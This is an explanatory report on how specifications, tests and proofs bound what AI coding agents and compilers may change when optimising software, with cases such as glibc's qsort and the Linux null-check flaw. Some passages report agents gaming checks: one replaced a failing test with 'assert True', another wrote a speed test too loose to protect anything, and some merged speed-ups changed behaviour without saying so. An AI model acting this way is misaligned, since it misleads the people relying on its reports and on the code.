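# Do specifications limit what an AI optimiser may safely change in a codebase?

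## Specifications, optimisers and acceptance checks

Software optimisation means changing a program so that it uses less time, memory or some other resource while still doing its job. Programmers have long done this by hand, compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions) do part of it automatically, and AI coding agents now do it too. A compiler applies a fixed set of transformations, but an agent can rewrite anything, including the algorithm, limited only by its instructions and the checks on its work. The question here is how well those limits protect the people who depend on the program.

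A codebase is the set of files from which programmers build a piece of software, including source code, settings, tests and documentation. It is usually kept in a repository, which stores every past version. Contributors propose changes as pull requests, each containing a set of edits and a description, and a maintainer either merges the request into the codebase or closes it. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A large project may have thousands of tests, but they cover only the inputs that somebody wrote down.

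An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a codebase. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent explores the repository, edits several files, runs tools and revises its edits based on the results. A profile, which records where a running program spends its time, is a natural starting point for optimisation. *AI Agents for Performance* (Shah, 2026) describes agents at Netflix that analyse profiles together with the exact version of the code in production. One pattern whose running time grew with the square of its input accounted for 8.8% of processor use during profiling. In *PerfAgent* (2026), the agent repeatedly proposes a patch, a controller re-runs selected tests and timings, and the fastest patch that still counts as correct goes into the next round.

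"Optimise" can refer to several goals. Peng and colleagues list nine dimensions of performance, including response time, memory, the size of the finished program, energy and build time. Improving one can worsen another. Caching, which stores a result so that the program need not compute it again, saves time but uses memory. Often nobody measures either effect. Among the agents' performance pull requests that offered any evidence for their claims, only 50.9% gave a performance figure, compared with 52.4% for human authors.

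Optimisations with unannounced changes in behaviour can reach software that people use. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 speed-up fixes that coding agents had written and public projects had merged, using data running to October 2025. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour in a way that the fix's description did not mention. One altered a rate limiter, which holds back clients that send too many requests, so that it let a throttled client through again once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another made a data store throw an error on the 32nd type of component. The fixes' own tests contained none of the inputs that exposed these changes. Qi and colleagues chose the 30 fixes by judgement, favouring small ones that they could run in isolation, so 14 in 30 does not estimate the rate for agents' work in general.

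Did those agents do anything they were not allowed to do? That depends on what the limits were, and so on the specification.

### The admissible set

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, written as prose, tests or logical formulas. CMU's teaching slides *Designing Interface Specifications* (2026) separate functional specifications from those about quality attributes. Here, "functional specification" means a statement of the results a program must give for its inputs, excluding any requirements on time, memory or code structure. It often consists of a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the result must meet if the input met the precondition.

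MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2025), a course reading, gives the example of a function called find, which takes a list and a value and returns a position in the list. The precondition is that the value occurs in the list, and the postcondition is that the returned position holds that value. One version of the function searches from the front and another searches from the back. If the value occurs twice, they return different positions, and both are correct. If the value does not occur, one returns the length of the list and the other returns −1, and both are correct because the precondition excluded that input.

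The reading draws this as a map. Every possible program is a point, and a specification marks out a region. The report calls that region the admissible set: all the programs that satisfy a given specification S. Write it A(S). An optimiser is then any process that searches for a program scoring better on some measure, and its ideal task has a compact form:

minimise cost(p) over all programs p in A(S)

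The optimiser may choose the fastest program inside the region. If most searches succeed near the end of the list, that is the back-to-front version of find, and a caller who relied on getting the earliest position gets a different answer. MIT calls the specification a "firewall". It lets the implementer change the program within the region, and it lets callers rely only on what the specification promises, not on how their current program behaves.

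A stronger specification allows a smaller set of programs. Adding "returns the lowest such position" to the specification of find excludes the back-to-front version but still allows the other. This addition is an example of refinement, which means changing a program or a specification so that it allows no behaviour the original forbade. Strengthening a specification can limit what the optimiser achieves, because the best program in the smaller set, by the optimiser's measure, can't be better than the best program in the larger one.

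An optimiser may minimise something other than what the user had in mind. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write programs together with proofs of their correctness, let agents choose their own program so long as it met the specification. It reports that the strongest agents used this freedom to replace algorithms that were hard to reason about with easier ones. For one task they submitted a 164-line program that enumerates permutations and picks the optimal one. This is a poor way to compute most things, because the number of permutations grows very quickly with the size of the input, but the specification allowed it and the agents were minimising proof effort. In five such cases they proved all 250 required properties of their own programs, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original ones.

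In optimisation, the existing program can serve as the specification, so nobody has to write one. A program used this way is called a reference implementation, and its replacement is equivalent if both programs give the same result on every permitted input. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) give an agent a function f and ask it to find a function f′ that minimises running time on a chosen workload, subject to a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. This requirement makes the set of admissible rewrites about as small as a functional specification can make it. The set can even be too small, as Ye and colleagues note, because callers who need a decimal result only to within some tolerance would accept a rewrite that rounds differently.

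### Acceptance checks

Nobody can look up whether a program is in A(S), so a substitute procedure has to decide whether to accept a changed program. This report calls that procedure the acceptance check. It may be a test run, a proof check, a human review or a mixture of these.

A program passes a test run if it gives the expected results on the tested inputs, whatever it does on the others. Ye and colleagues repeat Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of errors but not their absence. Adding tests rules out more wrong programs, but no finite set of tests can rule out all of them for a function with unlimited inputs.

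To produce a machine-checked proof, the programmer or agent states a property as a mathematical theorem about the program and writes a proof in a language that a computer can read. A small program called a kernel then checks every step. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, puts a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit in full. De Moura created Lean, the proof system that Ye and colleagues use. Machine-checked proofs are attractive for optimisation because the kernel rejects any faulty step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

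De Moura's example is zlib, a widely used compression library that an AI agent converted to Lean. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. No test suite could establish that, because there are too many inputs to try.

Proof checks can also reject a rewrite that is fast and equivalent to the original, because the agent could not find a proof within its budget. Such a rejection forgoes some speed but harms nobody who relies on the program.

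### Three ways the protection fails

In this report, a change is "safe" if it preserves what the people who rely on the program need, which may be more than S requires. This definition deliberately covers more than MIT's firewall, which holds callers responsible for relying on anything outside the specification. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between programmers, but changing behaviour that a caller relied on can still break the caller's program.

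With this definition, a specification protects people fully if two inclusions hold while S stays fixed:

programs the check accepts ⊆ A(S) ⊆ programs that meet people's needs

Each part of that can give way.

**S omits something that matters.** The zlib theorem by itself does not constrain the size of the output. The zlib format allows a compressor to store data uncompressed inside a wrapper. A "compressor" that always did this would satisfy the theorem and run very fast, but it would be useless because the purpose of a compressor is to make the output smaller. Better proof checking would not help, because the proof is valid. The problem is worse with an optimiser than with a human author, who would not think of shipping such a compressor. If the omitted property takes time to provide, a search for speed will favour dropping it.

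**The check accepts programs outside S.** Qi and colleagues describe a fix to a function that finds the common parent folder of a list of file paths. The agent added a performance test requiring the function to handle 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so a later change could make the function 2,000 times slower and still pass. The test was well intended, and someone reading its title would assume it protected the function's speed. When a check like this also determines an agent's score, the agent can score well without achieving what the check was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking.

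**Someone changes S.** Tests are files in the codebase, so an agent that can edit the program can usually edit them too. *Respect the Spec*, a short guide to programming with language models, reports that Anthropic's Sonnet model, unable to get a test to pass, replaced its contents with "assert True", a line that always succeeds. In another case, Sonnet was tidying up type declarations and renamed a field in a public function's output because the original name, "pass", was a reserved word in Python. Any code that looked up the old name would then have failed.

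Some optimisations are supposed to change an intermediate output, so the expected output stored in a test has to change too. In one compiler that Qi and colleagues examined, the agent made the system emit specialised instructions for whole numbers and decimals, and legitimately updated six files of expected output to match. Because those files were changed to fit the program's new output, they could not have caught a mistake in the change. Ye and colleagues prevent such edits by checking each submission in a fresh copy of the repository, where every existing definition must remain byte-for-byte identical.

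An omission is harder to tell from a weak check in practice than in theory. In the rate limiter example, if S is the project's test suite, the agent's version satisfied S and the fault is an omission. If S is the ordinary understanding that a rate limiter limits rates, the agent's version falls outside S and the check missed it. The right description depends on what counts as the specification, and few codebases contain a document that settles this. *Respect the Spec* counts public interfaces, the interfaces of outside systems and existing tests, but acknowledges that programmers will discover some boundaries only when a model crosses them.

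### Two readings of silence

Much of the disagreement about what an optimiser may do is about how to treat things the specification does not mention. The optimiser may change them freely on the permissive reading, but must leave them as they are on the conservative one.

Programmers use both the permissive and the conservative reading, often without saying so. MIT's treatment of find is permissive. The specification leaves open which of two matching positions to return, so the implementer may choose. The same text later discusses a function documented as returning the sum of the absolute values in a list. To save memory, the implementer overwrites the caller's list with the absolute values and adds those up. The returned sum is correct, but a caller who passes −5, −3 and −2 and then asks for the plain sum of the same list will get 10 instead of −10. According to the text, it is easy to blame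 the implementer for going beyond what the specification allowed. Since the documentation never prohibited altering the list, that judgement makes sense only on the conservative reading.

A course at the University of Washington makes the conservative reading a written rule. Each specification in the course has a "modifies" line listing the objects that a function may affect, and any object not on the list is "guaranteed to be untouched".

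Neither reading works in every case. The permissive one allows a faster function to delete a file that its specification never mentions. The conservative one, taken literally, rules out optimisation, because a functional specification does not mention running time, which the optimiser is meant to change. A workable reading has to specify which effects it covers. Programmers use the term "observable behaviour" for the effects of a program that matter under its specification. The hard cases are effects that people disagree about including, such as the order of results, the wording of an error message and peak memory use.

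An agent told to "make this faster and keep the tests passing" can't tell whether its user would allow changes to behaviour that the tests don't cover. The 14 unannounced changes that Qi and colleagues found, including the one to the rate limiter, were all allowed if the tests are the whole specification, but all violations if existing behaviour must stay the same.

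## How silence in a specification permits unwanted changes

The permissive reading comes from refinement, the process of turning a specification into a program step by step. Each design decision, such as which algorithm to use or what to do with an empty input, removes some programs from the admissible set A(S), until one is left. Computer scientists have studied refinement since at least the 1970s, according to *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Adam Chlipala's essay on generating software from precise specifications.

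When a specification leaves a decision open, human programmers often make it out of habit or by imagining what users would want. An optimiser instead chooses, from the candidates the specification allows, the one that scores lowest on the measure it is minimising.

Suppose users value some property q, and S says nothing about it. An ideal optimiser is certain to keep q only if

cheapest cost of a program in A(S) with q < cheapest cost of a program in A(S) without q

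If the two costs are equal, chance decides. How much the users value q appears on neither side.

### Sorting three orders

A shop keeps a list of orders, each with a date and a customer: (Mon, A), (Mon, B), (Sun, C). Sunday comes before Monday. The shop asks an agent for the fastest function that sorts the list by date.

A first specification for a function that sorts orders by date might require only that no order in the output comes directly after one with a later date. An empty list meets this condition because it contains no orders. No real sorting function can be faster than one that immediately returns an empty list, since it doesn't read or compare anything. A human reader would assume, without noticing, that the output must contain the same orders as the input. Formal specifications can have the same gap, because a logical formula can also hold for trivial reasons.

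The obvious repair is to add "and contains the same elements as the input". Three orders can stand in six arrangements, and two of them are in date order:

(Sun, C), (Mon, A), (Mon, B)

(Sun, C), (Mon, B), (Mon, A)

If k₁ orders share one date, k₂ share another and so on, the specification allows k₁! × k₂! × … outputs, so twenty orders from a single day can be listed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Suppose that orders join the list as they arrive, that A and B both request the last lamp in stock, and that the warehouse fills orders from the top of the sorted list. A gets the lamp under the old function, but B may get it under the new one, even though both functions are correct.

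A third requirement, that orders with the same date keep their original sequence, makes the sort "stable" and allows only one output. Merge sort, a common stable method, needs extra memory proportional to the length of the list, while several common methods that rearrange the list in place do not keep tied orders in their original sequence. An optimiser told to save memory has a reason to drop stability unless the specification requires it.

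Even the third version covers only the returned list. The function may return the right answer and also scramble the list the caller passed in. It may write a line to a log file for every comparison, or stop writing a line the shop's accountant reads every evening. To rule these out, the specification needs a frame condition, which states what an operation must leave unchanged.

Some properties that a specification leaves open are more likely to change than others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that an optimiser will often push variables outside its objective to extreme values. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes the warning and replies that it is not obviously true. The post considers this outcome likely where maximising the objective forces variables to take unusual values, and less clear where they need only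 take plausible ones. The sorting example fits this distinction. Changing the wording of an error message saves no time, so an optimiser seeking speed has no reason to do it, though it may still change the wording by accident in a wholesale rewrite. Preserving tie order takes memory, so an optimiser seeking lower memory use has a reason to drop it.

### Hyrum's law

The stable-sort problem happened in the GNU C Library, or glibc, which supplies basic functions to most programs on Linux. Its sorting function, qsort, had long used merge sort whenever enough memory was available, so it was stable in ordinary use. Neither the C standard nor POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires qsort to be stable.

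*stdlib* (Zanella, 2023), a change to the library's code made on 31 October 2023, removed the merge sort from qsort. It was meant to stop qsort from allocating memory, which would make it safe to call in more situations, and to eliminate a rare case in which a memory shortage made sorting very slow. The written standards permitted this change.

Five days later Rodríguez (2023), in *rustc SIGILL since qsort_r patches*, reported that the compiler for the Rust language now crashed whenever it built a program in release mode. The Rust compiler uses LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and a comparison function in LLVM relied on sorts never comparing an element with itself, which the new qsort did. By December, Weimer (2023), in *Review of the qsort situation*, had listed two kinds of breakage in LLVM, as well as a hang in a directory server and a test failure in an email program. Weimer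 expected much more breakage, especially in proprietary software. The comparison problem looked fixable, but Weimer called the lack of stability "the major issue" and saw no fix for it.

The new sort was also slower, taking 0.657 milliseconds on a list of 4,049 strings, against 0.543 for the version in the previous release. Weimer remarked that a faster qsort might have been a compelling reason to accept the broken programs. Maintainers can weigh speed against breakage, but an optimiser that minimises running time subject to the C standard can't, because neither its objective nor its constraint accounts for broken callers.

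In *stdlib*, Zanella (2024) restored merge sort on 15 January 2024 and described the dependence on stability as "an instance of Hyrum's law". The law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. In *GNU C Library 2.39 released*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, anton (2024) quotes the release notes on the episode, according to which the attempted changes "have shown deep application dependencies on undocumented behaviour".

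The qsort case supports the claim that programs come to depend on behaviour that is usual but not guaranteed. This is narrower than the claim about "every observable behaviour", which, taken literally, is exaggerated and impossible to test. The old qsort switched to an unstable method when memory ran short, and the restored one still does. In its *glibc* note for its enterprise version of Linux, Red Hat warns that equal elements can change places after a failed memory allocation and that the C standard does not require stability. Programs that rely on qsort for a stable sort are therefore still faulty, but the fault is unlikely to appear on a machine with plenty of memory.

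### What a compiler may assume

C and C++ compilers have long followed the as-if rule, which lets them transform a program in any way, so long as its observable behaviour is the same as if the computer had followed the source code literally. Observable behaviour means mainly what the program writes to files and screens, and accesses to memory marked "volatile". It does not include running time or the internal steps of a calculation. A compiler usually cannot inspect the code of a third-party library, so it cannot determine whether a call into that library has observable effects. According to *The as-if rule*, a reference page for C++ programmers, this is why optimisation leaves such calls alone. No comparable rule requires a coding agent to be careful when it does not know who relies on a behaviour.

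The rule sometimes allows more than one result. *General principles*, a chapter of the current draft C++ standard, requires only that the behaviour match "one of the possible executions". For instance, the compiler can often set the order in which a program evaluates a function call's arguments, much as the sorting function could put A and B in either order.

Some operations have "undefined behaviour", which means that the standard sets no requirement on what happens. Dividing by zero is one. null program's *The Value of Undefined Behavior* (2018) describes the purpose as giving compilers the slack to produce efficient code for each kind of machine. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of shifting the binary number 1 left by 32 places in a 32-bit variable, which yields 0 on ARM processors but 1 on x86 processors. If the standard required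 one answer, compilers would have to add a check to many shifts, and every program containing those checks would run slower.

Wang and colleagues state the resulting rule precisely. A compiler may replace a program P by P′ if, for every input, one of two conditions holds:

- P and P′ give the same result, and neither runs into undefined behaviour; or
- P runs into undefined behaviour, in which case P′ may do anything.

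The second condition has the same form as the precondition of MIT's find function, which allowed any return value when the item was missing from the list. But find's documentation stated its precondition in one line, while the conditions for undefined behaviour are scattered through a long standard and apply to almost every line of C.

In 2009 this freedom turned a small mistake in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, into a security hole. The code handled a pointer called tun. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds a special value meaning "no address". The function first read a field through tun and only afterwards checked whether tun was null. The compiler gcc then reasoned as follows:

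1. The program reads through tun.
2. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may assume that it never happens.
3. Therefore tun is not null.
4. Therefore the null check can never succeed, and deleting it changes nothing.

Normally the faulty read would only have made the kernel stop the offending process. If an attacker first made memory at address zero readable, however, the read would succeed, leaving the null check as the remaining defence. Because the compiler had removed the check, the attacker could then take control of the machine. The Register (2009) reported that the flaw affected kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1, and that the only vendor build to include it was a test version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5. Its report said the code "correctly checks" the pointer, but the programmer had put the check one line too late, and the compiler made that error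 far more dangerous.

Wang and colleagues call this kind of code "optimization-unstable". The rules of C let a compiler discard it, but the compiler could not do so if every operation had the meaning programmers tend to expect. To find such code, they built a checker named Stack, which runs an optimiser over a program twice, first without using undefined behaviour and then using it. Stack flags any code that only the second run can simplify away. Between July 2012 and March 2013 they used it on systems such as Linux and the database Postgres, and developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. Stack also flagged unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ in Debian, a Linux distribution.

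That 40% is not a rate of security holes. Of the 68 reports for Postgres, the developers promptly fixed 9 after Wang and colleagues showed them how to crash the database. Another 29 concerned checks that at least one existing compiler discarded. Four were harmless redundancies. The remaining 26 were what Wang and colleagues call time bombs, code that works today only because none of the compilers they examined can yet remove it.

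Code that relies on behaviour the specification leaves undefined may work only until the optimiser improves. Wang and colleagues tried six typical safety checks on successive versions of gcc. The 2001 version discarded one of the six, and the 2013 version discarded five because the compiler had become better at exploiting undefined behaviour. The fact that a codebase has worked under weak optimisers is therefore poor evidence that it will work under a strong one, and an AI agent can consider far more kinds of change than a compiler.

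Wang and colleagues say programmers should avoid undefined behaviour, but compiler writers should also rethink optimisations that sacrifice security. Options in gcc already switch off some of the compiler's assumptions, including the one about null pointers, but the resulting code is slower. The C++ committee has since slightly narrowed compilers' freedom. Under the older wording, one undefined operation released the compiler from every obligation for that run, even for earlier steps. *Partial program correctness*, a proposal to the committee, introduced checkpoints, and the current draft protects observable behaviour before a checkpoint from undefined operations after it.

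### Six agents and one vague contract

Gaps in a specification can cause trouble even when nobody has asked for faster code. Slides from the University of Texas at Austin, *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, describe an exercise in which six AI agents each built a rate limiter from the same short description. Two agents used Anthropic's Haiku model, two used Sonnet, one used Opus and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

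The design was a token bucket. Each client has a balance of tokens that starts full and refills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity. If the balance covers a request's cost, the limiter allows the request and subtracts the cost. Otherwise it denies the request and reports how long to wait before trying again. The description did not mention costs of zero or less, or costs above the capacity. All six builds then ran on the same sequence of 22 events.

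| Case left open | What the six builds did | What the slides require |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0 | 6 of 6 allowed the request | Reject it as invalid |
| Cost of −1 | 5 of 6 allowed it, and 4 raised the balance above capacity | Reject it as invalid |
| Cost of 10 with a capacity of 5 | 5 of 6 gave a finite waiting time | Deny it and mark it as never worth retrying |

With a full balance of 5, a cost of −1 passes the test because 5 is at least −1, and subtracting −1 leaves 6. The description capped refills at the capacity but did not cap the result of a subtraction. The oversized request is 5 tokens short, so at one token a second the natural answer is "wait five seconds". After the wait, the balance is still 5, so every retry gets the same answer.

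A team that treated agreement between separate builds as a sign of correctness would have accepted all three behaviours, the first of which was unanimous across the builds. The slides attribute the agreement to shared conventions and add that "agreement did not define correctness". It is also weak evidence here because five of the six agents ran on models from one company, so they were hardly independent. In addition, anyone who follows the description literally gets the zero and negative cases wrong, so careful readers will make the same mistake. The agreement does show how agents are likely to fill a gap in the specification if nobody closes it, but six builds of one small module are little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

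A guess of this kind becomes hard to change once other software depends on it. In the slides' example, a scheduler receives the five-second answer and queues a retry that can never succeed, and any later correction to the limiter changes an interface that the scheduler already relies on. *Intentional instability* (2025), an essay on AI-generated code, describes the same process with an error message. The specification requires the message to name every repeated marker in a file but leaves the wording open. An agent picks a wording and may write a test that passes only if the message matches it exactly. Once a user writes a program that extracts the names from the message, the wording becomes part of what the function must do.

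### The case for leaving things open

There are two reasons not to remove this risk by specifying everything. *Intentional instability* points out that a specification covering every minor detail would become so long that its author might as well write the function directly. The more important reason is that optimisation requires some freedom to change the code, and the conservative reading, taken literally, leaves none.

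Chlipala makes the positive case with SQL, a language for querying databases. An SQL query describes which rows the user wants and, unless it asks for an order, lets the database return them in whatever order its storage makes convenient. If the language fixed the order, a database that switched to a faster storage layout with the rows in a different order would have to sort them before answering. Chlipala thinks programmers insist on keeping more behaviour the same than they need to because they do not trust their specifications. With good enough requirements, Chlipala argues, a tool could replace one implementation with a faster one without telling anybody.

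The freedom a specification leaves to an optimiser can bring less speed than expected, so its benefit needs to be measured. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu, 2025) measured how much LLVM gains from undefined behaviour. For the benchmarks and kinds of undefined behaviour examined, the overall gains were "minimal". Where a program slowed down without these optimisations, small improvements elsewhere in the compiler could often recover the loss. The qsort change also used a freedom that the standards granted, and it made sorting slower. Neither result counts against SQL's freedom over row order, which allows a much wider choice of methods, but they suggest judging each freedom separately, by what it gains and by who may be relying on the behaviour it puts at risk.

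Chlipala makes the argument conditional on a specification so precise that any program satisfying it is acceptable. The test is to imagine the company's biggest competitor writing the program. If the specification requires only that the three orders be sorted by date, the competitor would return an empty list. If it also requires the output to keep the same elements, the competitor could arrange orders with the same date to annoy as many customers as possible. Even if it requires a stable sort, the competitor could fill the shop's disk with log lines. The test is useful because a specification that prevents deliberate harm should also prevent the harm an optimiser could do without any bad intent.

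Chlipala offers less on Hyrum's law, replying mainly that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help to avoid them. He adds that if the users are AI agents, developers could check each new release against those users' code, but leaves the equivalent for human users as an open research question. This reply suits new software that starts from a precise specification, but it helps little with an existing codebase, where callers have had years to form habits that nobody has fully listed.

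### Deliberate silence and oversight

A deliberate omission in a specification looks the same as an accidental one, and the best sign that it is deliberate is a sentence saying so. C++ has such a sentence for std::hash, a function that turns a value into a number for quick lookup. The documentation promises the same number for the same value only within a single run of the program, and it gives security as the reason. An implementation can mix in a fresh random number at each start, so that attackers can't prepare thousands of values that all land in the same slot and slow the program down. Callers of such an implementation also can't rely on getting the same number from one run to the next.

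*Intentional instability* proposes doing the same elsewhere. Since an agent can easily regenerate a function, the function's owner could tell the agent to change every unspecified behaviour each time, and learn from the complaints which behaviours belong in the specification. The essay concedes that this can be "very hostile" to users, who often have good reasons for what they rely on. The idea looks more reasonable as a test before release, with a company running several variants of a function against its own calling code to see what breaks. If the glibc developers had been able to run the new sort against every program that calls qsort, they would have found the programs that depended on the order of tied elements without upsetting anybody.

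A specification can also stay deliberately silent after the reason for the silence has gone. To allow for differences between machines, the C standard left undefined the result of shifting a signed 32-bit 1 left by 31 places. Wang and colleagues note that most modern processors give the same result. By 2013 the omission was mostly a source of mistakes, and the C++ committee was considering whether to define the result.

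Code sometimes contains evidence of what the programmer intended. Programmers rarely write a check that they expect to do nothing, so if a permitted optimisation would delete one entirely, the programmer most likely misunderstood the rules. Wang and colleagues argue that the compiler should then warn the programmer or find an efficient way to keep the check. Similarly, if an agent's change is allowed only because the specification doesn't mention it, and the change removes something that a person evidently wrote on purpose, the omission is probably an oversight.

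An agent can also ask a human about cases the specification leaves open. The Texas slides recommend that before editing anything, the agent should read the interface, its callers and its tests, and list every kind of input with its possible outcomes, without choosing between those outcomes. In the rate-limiter example, a human then approves three rules: reject costs of zero or less, never retry a request larger than the capacity, and handle simultaneous requests in call order. The list also offered "unspecified" as an option for simultaneous requests, so the human could have left that case open on purpose.

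Settling a question can also break callers. In the slides' example, the agent implements the approved rules and all its tests pass. But when it searches the calling code, it finds that `batcher.py` relies on every denied request having a finite waiting time. The rule against retrying oversized requests conflicts with this, so a human has to decide whether to change the file or the rule.

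## Stating what must stay unchanged

A simple specification for a bank transfer covers only the two accounts involved. Moving an amount m from account a to account b lowers one balance by m and raises the other by m:

balance′(a) = balance(a) − m

balance′(b) = balance(b) + m

The prime marks a value after the transfer. Suppose A holds 100, B holds 50 and C holds 70. A program that moves 30 from A to B and also empties C satisfies both equations, because C appears in neither.

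Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, trace this gap to having no way to state that a procedure changes only what it has to. The frame problem dates from the 1960s, when researchers who described actions in logic, so that a machine could reason about them, found that they also had to describe everything each action left alone. For example, they had to state that painting a box does not move it. Writing one such statement for every pair of an action and a fact soon becomes impractical. Fifty operations on 200 stored facts make 10,000 pairs, and each new operation adds 200 more.

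A default rule can replace most of these statements. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed that a fact which held before an action still holds afterwards unless something implies otherwise. Applied to a specification, this is the conservative reading, in which anything not stated or implied to change stays the same. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the rule remained untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers (programs that look for values making a formula true) made it usable in applications.

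Borgida and his co-authors borrow another technique from AI research. For each piece of data, the specification lists the procedures that may change it. For example, an account's balance changes only if somebody deposits into it, withdraws from it, or transfers money to or from it. The person who writes this rule doesn't need to foresee the procedures that an optimiser will add later. A new procedure that merges small accounts to save space would violate the rule, and a person would then have to decide whether to amend it.

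### Modifies clauses and the frame rule

Programmers more often attach the frame condition to the procedure. Dafny is a programming language whose users write specifications next to the code, and whose verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. The transfer looks like this:

```
method Transfer(a: Account, b: Account, m: nat)
  requires a != b && m <= a.balance
  modifies a, b
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) - m
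  ensures b.balance == old(b.balance) + m
```

The "modifies" line is the frame condition. The verifier checks every assignment in the method and rejects the method if one might write to an existing object not on the list. It therefore rejects a method that empties C. The University of Washington's course uses the same convention, but a human reader has to enforce it there.

The clause takes one line here, but it only limits where the method may write. `Transfer` may still change the owner's name on account a, unless the programmer narrows the clause to the balance field. If the bank keeps all its balances in one array, the method has to list the whole array. It may then change any account's balance again, so the programmer must add a postcondition that all entries except a and b keep their old values. Linked structures take more work. Inserting a value into a tree may change any of its nodes,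 so Dafny programmers usually maintain an extra variable, used only in proofs, that holds the set of objects in the tree. They must then prove that every method keeps this set up to date.

A modifies clause can also hinder an optimiser. If the clause for a function that computes shipping prices is empty, the function cannot save a price in an existing cache, because saving it is a write. Someone must first add the cache to the clause. The verifier also rejects a method that uses an unlisted object as scratch space and restores it before returning, even in a program where the temporary change could not affect any other code.

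Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, gets the same protection without a list. It uses statements of the form {P} c {Q}, meaning that if P holds before the program c runs, then c runs without a memory fault and Q holds if it finishes. The formula P ∗ R means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, one satisfying P and the other R. The frame rule is then:

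if {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}

It applies as long as c does not assign to a variable that R mentions. For the transfer, with A ↦ 100 meaning that memory cell A contains 100, the programmer proves

{A ↦ 100 ∗ B ↦ 50} transfer 30 {A ↦ 70 ∗ B ↦ 80}

If R is C ↦ 70, the rule shows that C still contains 70, and R can just as well describe the rest of the bank's memory. The rule is sound because a proof of {P} c {Q} must show that c touches no existing memory outside the part P describes. Nobody could prove the statement above for a program that empties C, because the statement's precondition doesn't include C. The condition that a and b differ also becomes unnecessary, because ∗ already places them in separate cells.

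The programmer must instead put the effort into describing memory, with a formula for the shape of each data structure. Structures that share memory are awkward to describe because they do not divide into separate parts, as when two lists point to the same customer record. Later versions of the logic handle sharing with fractional permissions, which let several parts of a program read a memory cell but allow only a part with full permission to write to it.

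Either technique would have settled whether the function that overwrote its caller's list with absolute values was allowed to do so. But both protect only what the logic models, which is usually memory. Neither covers log lines or network messages unless somebody adds them to the model.

### Drawing the boundary of a bug fix

Modifies clauses limit what a program does while it runs. When an agent edits a program, its user also needs a limit on how the new program may differ from the old one. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* gives a compact version for repairs. Kiro is a coding tool from Amazon. Its method uses a bug condition C, which picks out the inputs that trigger the bug, and a postcondition P, which defines what "fixed" means for them. If f is the old program and f′ the new one, then for every input x:

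- if C(x) is true, f′(x) must satisfy P
- if C(x) is false, f′(x) = f(x)

Kiro calls these the fix property and the preservation property.

The worked example is a one-line repair to code that deletes nodes from a binary search tree, where each node holds a value, with smaller values below it on the left and larger ones on the right. To delete a node with two children, the program looks for the smallest value in the right-hand branch. The faulty code began this search one step too low, at the right child's left child, and crashed if there was none. So C is "the node has two children and its right child has no left child". When that left child exists, starting one step too low still finds the smallest value, so C covers exactly the cases where the old code fails.

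Before editing anything, the agent writes tests for both properties and runs them on the old code. The fix-property tests should fail, which confirms the bug, and the preservation-property tests should pass. A testing library generates hundreds of random trees as test inputs.

Now suppose the agent defines C too narrowly. The bug report describes a crash on deleting 5, the root of a tree holding 5, 3 and 7, so the agent adds to C the condition that the node must be the root. Suppose another tree has root 10 with children 5 and 15, and 5 has children 3 and 7. The old program crashes on deleting either 10 or 5, but only the deletion of 10 falls inside C. Read literally, the preservation property requires the new program to keep crashing on deleting 5, so the correct one-line repair violates it. When a preservation test fails, Kiro narrows the patch, which here would mean adding a special rule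 that fixes the crash only for the root.

If C is too broad, say "the node has two children", many deletions that used to work are no longer protected from change and only have to satisfy P. As Kiro words it, P requires that the deletion does not crash, removes the node and keeps the tree in order. An empty tree satisfies P because P does not require the other values to survive, the same gap as in the shop's first sorting specification. With the exact C, this gap affects only deletions that used to crash, but with the broad C an agent could also discard the tree on deletions that had always worked. A more plausible rewrite might replace the deleted node with the largest value on its left, which is also a standard method but gives the tree a different shape.

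Running the tests on the old code does not reveal either mistake, because both wrong boundaries contain some tree that crashes, and one crash is enough to make the test of the fix property fail as predicted. Checking that every sampled input inside C fails on the old code would expose the broad boundary. Somebody could catch the narrow one by noticing a crash among the behaviours to be preserved. Kiro also shows C and P to the user before it writes any code, which may be the better safeguard if the user reads them closely.

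Preserving existing behaviour can take more work than fixing the bug. In RocketMQ, a messaging system, Kiro found that memory leaked because the program stored each entry under one key and tried to remove it under another, so no removal succeeded. The fix was again one line, but five distinct paths ran through the same code, and each scenario outside C needed its own preservation test. Kiro's *Bugfix specs* gives a prose template for these requirements: when some condition holds, the system "SHALL CONTINUE TO" do what it does now. Such a list protects only the behaviours that somebody thought of, whereas the formula covers every input outside C.

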